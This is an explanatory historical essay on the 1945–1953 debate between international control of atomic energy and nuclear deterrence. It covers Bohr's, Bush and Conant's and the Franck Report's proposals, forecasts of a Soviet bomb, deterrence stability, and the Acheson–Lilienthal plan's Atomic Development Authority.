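# International control or deterrence: the nuclear choice of 1945–1953 as a precedent for choosing a security system early

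## Basic ideas: the bomb, international control and deterrence

In the 1940s, "international control of atomic energy" meant placing nuclear materials, plants and weapons under an international body instead of leaving them to separate governments. The United States put a detailed proposal for such control to the United Nations in 1946. The Soviet Union refused it, and over the following decades both countries came to rely for their security on nuclear arsenals able to wreck each other's societies. Treaties limiting the number of nuclear-armed states came later and now exist alongside the arsenals. Politics did much to shape this outcome, but so did physics, because the control plans of 1946 followed closely from how a bomb is made.

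### From ore to weapon

A fission bomb gets its energy by splitting very heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron (one of the particles that make up nuclei) strikes a nucleus, the nucleus breaks apart and releases energy and more neutrons. These can split further nuclei. If each split causes more than one other, the reaction grows explosively.

Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, a study for the US State Department, concluded that uranium is the only natural substance able to sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Thorium, a slightly more abundant metal, cannot do so alone, though a country that already has a fair amount of uranium can use thorium to make more explosive material. Making a bomb therefore starts with obtaining uranium. Barnard and colleagues divided the work into the problems of getting the raw material, producing fissile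 material from it, and turning the fissile material into a weapon. Fissile material here means uranium-235 or plutonium in a form that can sustain the chain reaction of a bomb.

Enrichment is one of two ways to solve the middle problem. Natural uranium is nearly all uranium-238, and fewer than one atom in a hundred is uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs. The two are chemically alike, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by a very small difference in mass. The wartime enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were huge and used enormous amounts of electricity.

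The other way is a reactor, called a pile in the 1940s, which runs the chain reaction at a steady, controlled rate. Uranium-238 absorbs some of the neutrons and turns into plutonium within days. Plutonium is a different element, so a chemical plant can extract it from the used uranium, which is much easier than separating two kinds of uranium.

The last step is assembly, in which the weapon has to bring enough fissile material together quickly enough for the chain reaction to release a large amount of energy before the material blows itself apart. The United States had two working designs in 1945: Little Boy, which used uranium-235, and Fat Man, which used plutonium.

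Banning atomic weapons while keeping atomic energy is difficult because most of the steps towards them are the same. A reactor that makes plutonium also gives off heat, which can drive a generator. The plutonium can go into a bomb or fuel another reactor, and enriched uranium has the same two uses. Barnard and colleagues describe peaceful and military development as "interchangeable and interdependent" for much of their course. An inspector at the plant would see much the same machinery either way, because the difference lies in what the owner later does with the product.

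If every government kept its own reactors and promised not to make bombs, each would depend on the good faith of the others, and suspecting a rival of cheating would give it a motive to cheat too. The board therefore recommended that an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, own and operate the facilities for the dangerous steps, with inspection in a supporting role.

### One authority or several powers

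A security architecture is a lasting arrangement that protects states from a dangerous technology. In a centralized architecture, a single authority holds or controls the technology for everyone. *Negotiating International Control*, an official history from the US Department of Energy, describes the authority proposed in 1946 as a worldwide monopoly in most major areas of atomic energy. In a pluralistic architecture, several independent powers hold the technology and restrain one another. Real arrangements mix the two. Even the 1946 plan, which was about as centralized as a plan among sovereign states can be, left research and some power reactors under national control.

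Both systems can fail, in different ways. Bernard Brodie, a political scientist and one of the first to think through what the bomb meant for strategy, worried in *Implications for Military Policy* (1946) that one country might secretly break a control agreement. Because everyone else would have disarmed, the violator would have a monopoly on the bomb, which he thought one of the most disastrous situations imaginable. A country might cheat without planning a war, only because it feared that others were cheating too. He therefore wanted safeguards that were close to 100 percent effective, a severe standard for any inspection system. A pluralistic arrangement can tolerate some secrecy about how many bombs each side has, but it depends on no armed power ever coming to think that it would gain by attacking, which is also hard to guarantee.

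Whether a country gains by attacking depends largely on the offense-defense balance, which is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending, at a given state of technology. One part of the balance is cost, or how much a defender must spend to offset each dollar an attacker spends. The other is timing, or whether a country does better by striking or by waiting, given the forces it already has. Countries that want to keep what they have can all be fairly secure at once if waiting is safe, but if striking first wins, even a government with no wish for conquest has a reason to attack.

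States have often judged this balance wrongly. In 1914 most European leaders expected quick offensives to decide the war, but trenches and machine guns stopped those offensives. Between the wars Britain and France expected defense to dominate again, but in 1940 the German army overran France in weeks. Brodie used the French General Staff of 1940 as a warning to American officers who had not adjusted to the bomb.

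### Protection without defense

Deterrence means using the threat of retaliation to prevent an attack that could not be blocked. It relies on the power to hurt, which the economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, distinguished from brute force, the power to win battles. Brute force works by being used, and two armies cannot both overcome each other, because one side's strength offsets the other's. Two countries can both hurt each other, however, because one side's pain does not reduce the other's. The power to hurt also works best when held in reserve as a threat. A country that cannot shield its cities may therefore still be safe from attack if its enemy's cities are equally exposed and it keeps the means to strike them.

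Deterrence between nuclear powers is only as reliable as their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A disarming first strike is an attack that destroys the victim's nuclear forces before the victim can use them. A state has a secure second strike if its nuclear forces can survive a first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage on the attacker.

### Undefendable cities and vulnerable forces

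Early discussion of the bomb tended to conflate the claim that nobody can defend a city against atomic attack with the claim that an attacker can destroy the victim's power to retaliate.

Brodie accepted the claim about cities. Before 1945, air defense had worked by attrition. Bombers had to return night after night to ruin a city, so a defender could blunt the campaign by shooting down a modest share of them on each raid. With atomic bombs, a single aircraft that gets through can ruin a city. Brodie wrote that a highly efficient defense might shoot down nine planes out of ten and the country would still lose its cities.

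J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, concluded that the bomb was a weapon for aggressors, with surprise and terror built into it. Brodie replied that Oppenheimer had assumed, without saying so, that the attacker would have no retaliation to fear. An attacker who must expect retaliation gains little from destroying the enemy's cities a few hours or days before losing its own. Even a good chance of retaliation, or the attacker's belief that there is one, may be enough to deter an attack.

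In an invented example, two countries, North and South, each have ten large cities and a hundred bombers carrying one bomb apiece. One bomb destroys a city or an airfield. Air defenses on both sides shoot down nine attackers in ten. Neither country can protect its cities, because if the other sends all its bombers against them, ten will get through, enough to destroy all ten cities.

Suppose South keeps its hundred bombers in pairs on fifty scattered airfields, and North sends all its bombers to destroy them. Ten get through and wreck ten airfields, destroying twenty aircraft. South's other eighty bombers take off and eight reach their targets, so North loses eight of its ten cities and has no bombs left. If North had attacked South's cities instead, all hundred of South's bombers could have retaliated and North would have lost all ten cities, so North is ruined whichever targets it chooses.

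Suppose instead that South keeps its hundred bombers on two large airfields and everything else is the same. North sends forty aircraft against each field. About four should reach each one, and there is about a 97 percent chance that both are hit at least once. South's bombers are destroyed on the ground. North's cities are untouched, and it still has twenty bombers with which to threaten South's cities and dictate terms.

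If North's bombers also sit on two airfields, South can do the same to North. Whoever strikes first may then win, and both governments know it. Even if neither wants a war, in a crisis each has to ask whether the other is about to attack, and whether the other is asking the same about it. A government that waits to find out could lose everything. Strategists call this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

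The two versions differ only in where the bombers are based. Both have the same number of bombs, the same air defenses and equally vulnerable cities.

*The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, a set of university course notes, puts the point in a formula. Let D1 be the damage one side can do by striking first and D2 the damage it can do by striking second, and let d1 and d2 be the same quantities for its rival. The differences D1 − D2 and d1 − d2 measure what each country gains by disarming the other before it can strike. The notes measure instability by their product:

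(D1 − D2) × (d1 − d2)

With damage counted in cities, scattered bombers on both sides give (10 − 8) × (10 − 8), or 4. Two airfields on each side give very nearly (10 − 0) × (10 − 0), or 100. The notes sort the main possibilities as follows, with the United States as side A and the Soviet Union as side B.

| Situation | Damage A can do, striking first / second | Damage B can do, striking first / second | Result |
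|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly of A | modest / modest | zero / zero | stable |
| Delicate balance | large / small | large / small | unstable |
| Superiority of A | large / large | large / small | stable |
| Mutual deterrence | large / large | large / large | stable |
| Mutual defense | small / small | small / small | stable |

"Stable" has a narrow meaning in this table. The product measures the pressure that two frightened sides put on each other, so it is zero if either side has nothing to fear. A monopoly therefore counts as stable, even though the monopolist could attack without facing nuclear retaliation. Brodie listed monopoly first among the situations in which an aggressor has least reason for restraint, and his view seems the better guide to how a country without the bomb would see its position.

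The claim that retaliatory forces can survive a first strike may be true at one time and false at another. Brodie thought in 1946 that an aggressor could hardly count on eliminating every means of retaliation with the first blow. He cited the German launching sites for V-1 and V-2 missiles, which kept operating under thousands of tons of Allied bombs until troops occupied the ground, though he allowed that atomic bombs might do better. A later Hoover Institution critique of *The Absolute Weapon*, the book that contains his essay, makes the related objection that a bomb big enough to flatten an unprepared city may do little damage to a target whose only protection is hardening. The destruction of Hiroshima is therefore weak evidence that an atomic bomb would destroy a well-protected bomber force.

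By the late 1950s, as hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles arrived, the estimate of what deterrence required had changed considerably. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter even an enemy with ten thousand missiles. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1958) calculated that even if the ten bombers were at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand anything short of being inside the crater, each would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack aimed at it. He argued that deterrence depends on the ability to strike back after being attacked. The force must survive the first blow, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defenses and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. A peacetime count of weapons is a poor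 measure of whether a force can do this. The superpowers needed years of expensive work to build forces that plausibly could.

Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, compared two retaliatory forces to an exchange of hostages. On that view, a weapon that can kill civilians but cannot hit the enemy's missiles and bombers is more stabilizing, because it gives neither side a reason to strike first. A more accurate weapon that can destroy those forces and spare cities seems more humane but may make war more likely.

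### The position in late 1945

At the end of 1945 only the United States had the bomb, and it had very few. Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, counts six, while the table *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles* lists two. The first delivery system was a B-29 bomber carrying a single weapon (Norris 2013, *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*), and no rocket could reach beyond about 200 miles. In November the United States, Britain and Canada had agreed to seek control of atomic energy through the United Nations, which was only a few months old. They had also declared that no adequate military defense against the bomb was possible and that no single nation could keep a monopoly of it. In December the Soviet Union accepted the idea of a UN commission.

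They were therefore fairly sure about the cities. They could know almost nothing about retaliatory forces, because no second nuclear power existed and nobody had yet built the missiles, submarines and warning systems on which the answer would depend. But the board of consultants also feared that if governments delayed, an arms race would gain too much momentum to stop. Should governments in that position put a dangerous technology under one authority, or trust several armed powers to restrain one another, before anyone can tell whether attack or defense will have the advantage?

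## What was known and believed about the bomb in 1945 and 1946

A small group of scientists and officials began debating the choice between international control and deterrence more than a year before anyone had tested a bomb. They argued in secret, mostly by memorandum, and had worked out much of the case for international control by the time the public first heard of atomic weapons in August 1945.

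### Bohr's case for asking early

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943, and the British government told him about the secret American and British bomb project. He met Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, in May 1944. Bohr (1944) wrote in *Bohr Letter to Churchill* that he was impressed by how much less effort the work at the American plants had needed than might have been expected. The engineers also kept finding easier ways to make the materials and more powerful ways to use them. If the bomb was getting easier to build, other industrial countries would be able to build it too.

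Bohr developed the argument in a memorandum of July 1944 for President Franklin Roosevelt, whom he met in August. *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) includes long extracts from it. He predicted that nations would compete in secret unless they agreed on control in good time. Preventing this, he argued, would take unusual openness about industry and military preparations, which no government would accept without a guarantee of common security in return. Bohr wanted the United States and Britain to raise the matter with the Soviet Union while the three were still wartime allies. He thought the discussion would be useful in itself, because governments could judge each other's sincerity only once they began to say what they would concede.

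In a second memorandum, of March 1945, Bohr warned that an approach made after rival preparations were well advanced might look like coercion, which no great nation could be expected to accept. He thought supervisors with the right to look could easily follow the production of active materials, because it took such distinctive efforts. But as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the control proposals, he gave no specifics on verification, the order of steps or what would happen to existing plants and weapons. He also had little evidence of how Stalin would respond. He expected a welcome because everyone shared the danger and scientists had cooperated well across borders before the war.

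Churchill and Roosevelt turned Bohr down. Their agreement of September 1944, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), named after the British code word for the project, rejected telling the world about the bomb with a view to international control and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities. A few days later Roosevelt asked Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, whether Bohr could be trusted. In *Bush's Memo of Conference*, Bush (1944) recorded his impression that Bohr favored immediate disclosure, use of the bomb as a threat against Germany, and a peace kept by the Americans and British through their joint control of the bomb. The last part is close to the opposite of what Bohr had written, so at least one of the president's main advisers did not know what Bohr was proposing.

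### Bush and Conant on the limits of secrecy

Roosevelt seemed to want a close atomic partnership with Britain after the war. Bush feared that pursuing this without regard to the rest of the world would damage relations with Russia, but he could not say so at the meeting because Churchill's adviser Lord Cherwell was in the room. In *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush complained that the president had thought the matter only part way through.

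James Conant, the chemist who received that complaint, chaired the National Defense Research Committee. On September 30 he and Bush sent a joint memorandum to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. They estimated the American and British lead at three or four years. The basic physics was common knowledge, and they doubted that anyone could monopolize the raw materials. The two countries could not count on staying ahead, because an accident of research might one day give another country an advantage as large as the American one. Burr (2005) notes in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, a collection of the documents, that the memorandum already discussed hydrogen bombs. A country that built those first could largely make up for being late with atomic bombs.

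Bush and Conant's remedy was a free exchange of scientific information under an international organization, whose staff would have unimpeded access to laboratories, industrial plants and military facilities throughout the world, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*. Zaidi and Dafoe add that manufacturing and military details would stay secret. The proposal was more concrete than Bohr's plan, but nobody had ever inspected a great power's military plants in peacetime, so Bush and Conant had no trial to cite. To get something like one, they worked openly on rules for germ weapons with the secret aim of testing ideas for controlling the bomb, as the historian Alex Wellerstein describes in *Biological Warfare* (2012).

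Roosevelt never received the proposal. Neither Bush nor Stimson had forwarded it by the time he died in April 1945.

### The Franck Report

In May 1945 Stimson set up the Interim Committee, a group of senior officials, to advise on the use of the bomb and on policy after the war. Seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, with the physicist James Franck as chairman, wrote to the committee in June. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) is best known for opposing an unannounced attack on Japan, but much of it is about whether the United States could make itself safe without an international agreement.

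They thought secrecy would protect the United States for a few years at most, because Soviet scientists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and had enough experience to retrace the American steps. They did not expect control of uranium to protect it any better. Western powers held the largest known deposits, but the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and already mined radium, which occurs in uranium ore, so they considered it rash to assume that the Soviets had no large reserves.

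Franck and colleagues accepted that American industry could build more and better bombs than any rival's. They did not think this lead would deter an attack, and thought it might even invite one, because a rival afraid of being outgunned could be tempted to strike suddenly before the gap grew. The attacker could hide bombs in American cities in advance and explode them all at once. The United States would have to retaliate by air against a country whose people and factories might be spread over a huge territory.

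The Franck Report saw dispersal as the only protection if no international agreement was reached. It estimated that an attacker with ten tons of atomic explosives could destroy at least 500 square miles. In 1945 a planner could pick a hundred blocks of five square miles each whose loss would cripple the United States. If the country spread its factories and people so thinly that no 500 square miles mattered that much, an attack would not be worthwhile. The report gave the country's area as six million square miles, about twice the true figure, but the argument does not depend on it. The report admitted that the difficulties of dispersal were "staggering," and the proposal is best read as a sign of how little the committee expected from retaliation.

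The Franck Report offered two methods of control. An international board could ration uranium ore, with agents living at the mines, so that no country got enough to produce bomb material on a large scale. This would be fairly simple, but it would also rule out nuclear power. Alternatively, countries could produce as much as they liked while the board kept account of every pound of uranium. Under this second method, however, a government could legally stockpile fissile material and turn it into bombs as soon as it broke the agreement. The report mentioned denaturing as a possible answer. This meant mixing the material with other isotopes (atoms of the same element with a different mass) so that it could still fuel a power plant but not a bomb. A violator would first need to purify it, by a process that Franck and colleagues expected to take two or three years to develop. They gave no test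 results for this. They insisted that control would in any case need real inspection, since no nation could stake its existence on other nations' signatures.

The Franck Report warned that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would make it hard to persuade other countries that the United States could be trusted to give the weapon up. It recommended a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island instead. If agreement on international control looked unlikely, even a demonstration might be a mistake, because it would show rivals that the bomb worked and start the arms race earlier. In that case, the report favored delaying the race until the United States had learned to convert the common kinds of uranium and thorium into fissile material. It estimated that this could provide a substantial stockpile in five or six years.

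### How long before a Soviet bomb?

Much of the disagreement over policy came from different forecasts of how long the American monopoly would last. If it was going to last decades, the government could use it as an advantage in diplomacy and put off any bargain, but if it would last only a few years, there was much to lose by waiting. The published and secret estimates differed by more than a factor of ten.

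| Who estimated | When | Time until another country, usually the Soviet Union, had the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | 3 to 4 years |
| Franck and colleagues | June 1945 | 3 to 4 years to overcome the American head start, 8 to 10 to draw even |
| Stimson | September 1945 | 4 to 20 years |
| Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | 1945 | 20 years; by one press account, 20 to 60 |
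| Irving Langmuir, chemist | about 1946 | possibly 3 years |
| Brodie | 1946 | 5 to 10 years to produce bombs in quantity |

The figures are not quite comparable, because a first bomb is a much smaller achievement than steady production and the starting dates differ. But Groves was also thinking about ore and factories, while the scientists asked how long competent physicists would need once they knew that a bomb was possible. The United States and Britain had set up a joint trust in 1944 to buy uranium, and Groves believed that it controlled nearly all the world's known high-grade ore. He also had a low opinion of Soviet industry.

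Some of the contractors who had built the American plants shared part of Groves's view, though their estimates were shorter. According to the notes of an Interim Committee meeting on June 1, 1945, Walter Carpenter of DuPont, which built the Hanford plutonium plant, said that the Soviet Union would need at least four or five years to build such a plant, even if it had the basic plans. James White of Tennessee Eastman, which ran an enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, doubted that Soviet factories could make equipment precise enough for the job. Both men knew the engineering far better than Franck's group did. Langmuir, a Nobel Prize winner who had visited the Soviet Union in the summer of 1945, knew more about the country than they did. Time's *World War III Preview* reported that he scoffed at Groves's figures and thought highly of Russian scientists.

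No one on the American side had the facts needed to settle how soon the Soviet Union could build a bomb. They did not know how much uranium it had, how much low-grade ore it was willing to mine, how high a priority Stalin would give the work, or how much his spies had already told him. According to the Department of Energy, when Harry Truman, Roosevelt's successor, mentioned a powerful new weapon to Stalin at the Potsdam conference in July 1945, he had no idea that Stalin already knew about the bomb through espionage. Estimates that assumed a country working alone from published physics were therefore based on a false assumption. The Soviet test of August 1949 provided the first real check on the estimates.

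Opinions about the forecast tended to match opinions about policy. Groves argued in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that the future would be safer if the United States kept its lead. James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, wanted to push ahead with production and use the monopoly to make the Soviets easier to deal with. The Interim Committee leaned toward Byrnes's view, tentatively recommending that the country stay ahead while seeking adequate political agreements with the Soviet Union.

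### Stimson changes his mind

Stimson's views shifted during 1945. In his *Memorandum discussed with the President* of April 25, 1945, he told Truman that no other nation could reach the American position for some years but that the United States would almost certainly not keep its monopoly indefinitely. At Potsdam he doubted that any control organization could work with a police state as a member, and he suggested using the monopoly to change the character of the Soviet government. By September he had abandoned that idea because he thought a demand for internal reform would cause so much resentment that agreement would become less likely.

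*Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (Stimson, 1945) proposed that the United States make a direct offer to Moscow after talks with Britain. The United States would stop improving and making bombs if the other two governments agreed to do the same. It might also impound its existing bombs if all three governments agreed not to use one in war without the consent of all. France and China could join later, and the United Nations last. Stimson thought this order was the most important part of the program, because the Soviets would not take seriously a plan from a large conference that included many small countries.

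He acknowledged that an early approach might let the Soviet Union start production a little sooner. But if the United States went on negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip," Soviet suspicion would grow and a later bargain might be impossible. He judged this the greater risk. He wrote that whether the Soviets needed four years or twenty to build the bomb mattered less than whether they were willing partners by the time they had it, so his advice depended less on the forecast than anyone else's.

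Stimson's proposal also depended on his belief, from long experience, that you make a man trustworthy by trusting him. He could not show that this was true of Stalin's government and offered no evidence for it. He also did not mention inspection in the memorandum, though Franck's group had considered it indispensable. Patterson backed the proposal in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* after the cabinet discussed it on September 21, but Truman did not adopt it.

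### The Agreed Declaration and the United Nations

On November 15, 1945, Truman, British Prime Minister Clement Attlee and Canadian Prime Minister Mackenzie King set out the official position in the Agreed Declaration. They stated that the bomb's destructive power was unprecedented, that there could be no adequate defense against it, and that no country could have a monopoly on it. These views were by then common among the scientists. The leaders therefore concluded that responsibility for control lay with the whole civilized world.

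The rest of the text was more guarded. The three leaders conceded that no system of safeguards would by itself stop a nation bent on aggression from making atomic weapons. They offered to share basic science but withheld detailed information on practical uses until all nations accepted effective, enforceable safeguards. So they denied that the monopoly could last but meant to keep its most useful secrets for the time being. These positions were consistent, but a government without the bomb could easily take the secrecy as the real policy.

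They asked for a UN commission to propose ways of exchanging science, confining atomic energy to peaceful uses, eliminating atomic weapons from national arsenals, and protecting countries that complied against those that cheated. The work was to go in stages, each building the confidence needed for the next. Bush had just sent Byrnes a similar plan. As Zaidi and Dafoe summarize it, the plan began with the spread of scientific information, went on to inspection and a gradual exchange of technical knowledge, and ended with the United States converting its bombs to peaceful uses. Groves and Bush also suggested a voluntary first gesture. They wrote that its only disadvantage for the United States would be that the material could not be used in bombs without a period of preparation.

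Byrnes took the proposal for a commission to the foreign ministers' conference in Moscow in December. He had been one of the main advocates of using the bomb as leverage, and Zaidi and Dafoe attribute his change of course to the bomb's failure to help him in negotiations with the Soviets. His draft kept the stages but allowed work on one to begin before the previous one was complete. The Soviet government agreed to a commission on condition that it answer on security matters to the Security Council, where each permanent member has a veto. On January 24, 1946, the General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission, made up of the Security Council's members and Canada.

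This was nearly the reverse of the order Stimson had recommended, and it came after the bomb was used, although Bohr had hoped it would come before. All parties had accepted only a forum for discussing control. The American proposal came from the 1946 report by Barnard and colleagues, which built on the same premises.

### Retaliation as an alternative

Those premises could support deterrence as well as international control. If there is no defense against the bomb and no lasting monopoly on it, at least two countries will soon be able to destroy each other's cities, and neither would have an obvious reason to start a war.

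Jacob Viner, an economist at the University of Chicago, doubted the nearly universal assumption that the bomb gave a huge advantage to whoever struck first. In *The Implications of the Atomic Bomb for International Relations*, a lecture he gave the day after the Agreed Declaration and published in January 1946, he argued that a country that had lost its cities but made the obvious preparations could destroy the attacker's cities within hours. Brodie later made much the same argument against Oppenheimer.

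The argument depends on countries taking obvious precautions. Viner took it for granted that no country with atomic bombs would be foolish enough to keep its stocks and launching sites in a few vulnerable places. In terms of the earlier example of North and South, he assumed fifty airfields and gave little attention to the possibility of two.

Brodie, who drew on Viner, was more careful about this in *The Absolute Weapon*, published in June 1946. He held that the first step in any American security program must be to guarantee the ability to retaliate. This meant dispersing the force, storing bombs underground and keeping the retaliatory units separate from the rest of the country, so that nobody could divert them to help the ruined cities. He also saw that if 2,000 bombs were enough to destroy either country's economy, a rival's 6,000 would give it only a small advantage. This answers the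 fear in the Franck Report that the weaker side would feel forced to strike, since a country that already has enough bombs does not need to match its rival. But it does not help a country that has only a few bombs while its rival's stock grows.

William Borden, a former bomber pilot then at Yale Law School, disagreed in *There Will Be No Time*, published later in 1946. While returning from a raid in 1944, he had seen a German V-2 rocket shoot past his aircraft towards England, and he thought rockets carrying atomic bombs would decide the next war. He argued that an intelligent attacker would leave the cities alone at first and try to disarm the enemy by striking its bombs and rockets. He expected a short contest between the two atomic forces, over before either country could mobilize. The United States would therefore need a force ready at all times, in bases underground or under the sea,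 far from its cities. He did not expect this force to keep the peace for good, because he thought sovereign states would eventually fight unless a world government replaced them.

Borden's practical advice was close to Brodie's, since both wanted a retaliatory force that could survive an attack. They disagreed about what an enemy would target and how far anyone could rely on such a force to deter war. Borden seems to have been right about the targets, and Viner's picture of two sides destroying each other's cities is a poor description of the war to be feared. This makes deterrence depend on whether the retaliatory force would survive, but does not refute it.

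Borden, Viner and Brodie had no evidence on whether a retaliatory force would survive an attack. The attack Borden described needed accurate long-range rockets and good intelligence about hidden bases, and neither existed. It also needed many bombs, and the size of the American stockpile was secret. In April 1945 Groves had expected one uranium bomb about every sixty days after the second. At that rate fifty would have taken more than eight years, though plutonium was expected to yield more bombs. A planner with so few weapons would be tempted to save them for cities, as Viner supposed, while one with thousands could consider the war Borden described. Viner and Brodie could not point to any case in which fear of atomic retaliation had restrained a government.

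## The Acheson–Lilienthal plan and how it was meant to work

The United States had persuaded other governments to set up a UN commission on atomic energy before it knew what to propose there. On January 7, 1946, Byrnes appointed a committee to work out a proposal, chaired by Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State. The other members were Bush, Conant, Groves and John McCloy, a former Assistant Secretary of War. The committee wanted the technical facts first, so on January 23 it appointed a board of consultants to collect them and draft a plan.

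David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power and development agency, led the board. The other members were Oppenheimer; Chester Barnard, president of New Jersey Bell Telephone; Charles Thomas, a vice president of the chemical firm Monsanto; and Harry Winne, a vice president of General Electric. Four of the five ran large enterprises, and the body the board designed looks more like a company than a police force. The board worked almost full time for just over seven weeks, visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, and signed its report on March 16. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) names Oppenheimer as the report's primary author.

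The study by Barnard and colleagues, usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, supplied the physics of the American proposal. Byrnes published it at the end of March as a basis for discussion, not as policy. The board had expected only to list alternatives and their weaknesses, but its members agreed on a single plan and believed that others who studied the same facts would come to agree as they had. That inference was optimistic, since all five were Americans and none was responsible for the security of a country without the bomb.

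The board set six requirements for any workable plan:

1. It must reduce enforcement to a task of manageable size.
2. It must give clear and reliable danger signals, early enough for other nations to act alone or together.
3. It must provide security if it works. If it fails, "any nation such as the United States" must still be relatively secure compared with any other.
4. It must develop the useful side of atomic energy as well as suppress the harmful side.
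5. It must be able to cope with new dangers as the technology changes.
6. It must be international, and it must minimize rivalry between nations in the dangerous parts of the work.

The third requirement could mean that a collapse should leave no nation worse off than its rivals, or that it should leave the United States ahead. The plan aimed for the first outcome once it was fully in place, and for the second during the transition.

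### Why inspection alone would not do

The board started with the idea most people started with in 1945, a treaty that would ban bombs, leave mines and reactors in national hands, and send inspectors to check compliance. The second of the Franck Report's two methods was a version of this. A technical committee of Manhattan Project scientists and engineers had already studied how inspection might work. After drawing on the committee's papers, the board concluded unanimously that such a system offered no prospect of security.

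One problem with inspection was the amount of work it would take. Peaceful and military production share most of their steps, so inspectors would have to watch every stage of every route from ore to weapon, and no single checkpoint would be reliable enough to let them neglect the others. A diffusion plant enriches uranium by pumping it as a gas through porous barriers. Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate that any real hope of preventing diversion from one such plant, if a national government ran it, would require 300 inspectors. They would check meters and accounts, and also question people of any rank and keep track of where scientists, technicians and probably students were working. The board did not show how the figure of 300 was reached, so it is best read as a rough indication of scale.

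A second difficulty was that inspectors could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of, and a government that discovered such a principle and meant to cheat would keep it secret. The board pointed out that no law of nature required enrichment plants to be as large as those at Oak Ridge. An agency that only inspected would fall behind the people it was inspecting in technical knowledge. It would also have trouble hiring good people, since the board thought the job would appeal to the sort of man who had joined the Prohibition squads.

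The board gave most weight to the effect on the countries under inspection. Foreigners with special privileges would ask questions in mines and factories, and each question would imply that the host government might be lying. Sooner or later someone would bribe, threaten or obstruct an inspector, or be accused of it. The board expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone. Nations would also go on competing legally for ore and for plants that they could convert to bomb production, which would make them more suspicious of one another.

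Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, points out that only some of these arguments are technical and that the rest are judgments about politics and organizations. Some members of Acheson's committee did not share those judgments. Conant and Groves thought the board had played down inspection too much, and Conant considered free access for inspectors vital. McCloy wondered whether the plan might open up Soviet society, but Acheson did not believe an agreement on atomic energy could settle the basic quarrel between the United States and the Soviet Union. Lilienthal made some changes to satisfy Conant and Groves, though the passages on inspection remained negative in tone. The board had no experience of nuclear inspection to draw on, because nobody had tried it.

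### Dangerous and safe activities

The board expected inspection to fail as long as rival nations did dangerous work, so it proposed to give that work to an Atomic Development Authority. It called an activity dangerous if the activity solved one of the three main problems of bomb-making, or could do so with subtle alterations. Nations, companies and universities could do the rest, mostly under licence.

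| Activity | Who would carry it out |
|---|---|
| Prospecting, mining and refining of uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | The Authority only |
| Enrichment of uranium | The Authority only |
| Reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that extract it | The Authority only |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority only |
| Radioactive tracers for medicine, science and industry | Anyone |
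| Small research reactors with denatured fuel | Nations and private bodies, under licence |
| Large power reactors with denatured fuel | Nations and private bodies, under licence and some supervision |

In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the board rejected a complete monopoly, though it would have been simpler to define, because it would be hard to live under and would bring back, to a lesser degree, the irritation and deceit that made inspection unattractive. Leaving much of the field open would also keep the Authority's experts in touch with outsiders and make the organization less insular.

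Power reactors were on the border between safe and dangerous activities. A licensed reactor might produce between 100,000 and 1,000,000 kilowatts, about the range of a large power station. It would burn fissile material leased from the Authority and have no place to insert uranium or thorium, which could be used to make more. This might require building the structure with iron or lead parts that could not be removed. The Authority's own, more dangerous reactors would make the fuel, and the heat they gave off could also be used for power. The board estimated that every kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one from a dangerous reactor. About half of the world's atomic power would therefore come from the international monopoly, however freely it granted licenses.

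The board expected the boundary between safe and dangerous activities to change, because new discoveries would make some safe activities dangerous and perhaps some dangerous ones safe. The Authority would therefore have to keep revising it. The board admitted that it would be hard to take an activity back from a nation that had already built an industry on it, and left the procedure to whoever wrote the charter.

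### The case of the uranium mine

The board used uranium mining to show how the division of labor changed what counted as a violation. It first considered a treaty that let nations mine uranium for peaceful purposes. Inspectors would learn nothing from finding a mine, because mines would be legal. They would have to follow the ore through the refinery and the reactor, then judge what the owner meant to do with the plutonium. If a mine should have delivered 1,000 tons of ore in a year and its books were 20 tons short (the figures are invented), the government could blame faulty scales, and it might be telling the truth. Other countries would have to either accuse it on thin evidence or let the matter drop.

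Under the plan, only the Authority could mine uranium, so anyone else's mine would be a violation, even if the owner claimed peaceful intentions. An inspector would not have to judge what the ore was for. As *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* puts it, "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal." The same rule would cover a reactor for making plutonium, an enrichment plant or a stockpile of thorium. An illegal mine would be a particularly useful warning because mining is the first step, and the violator would still have years of work ahead.

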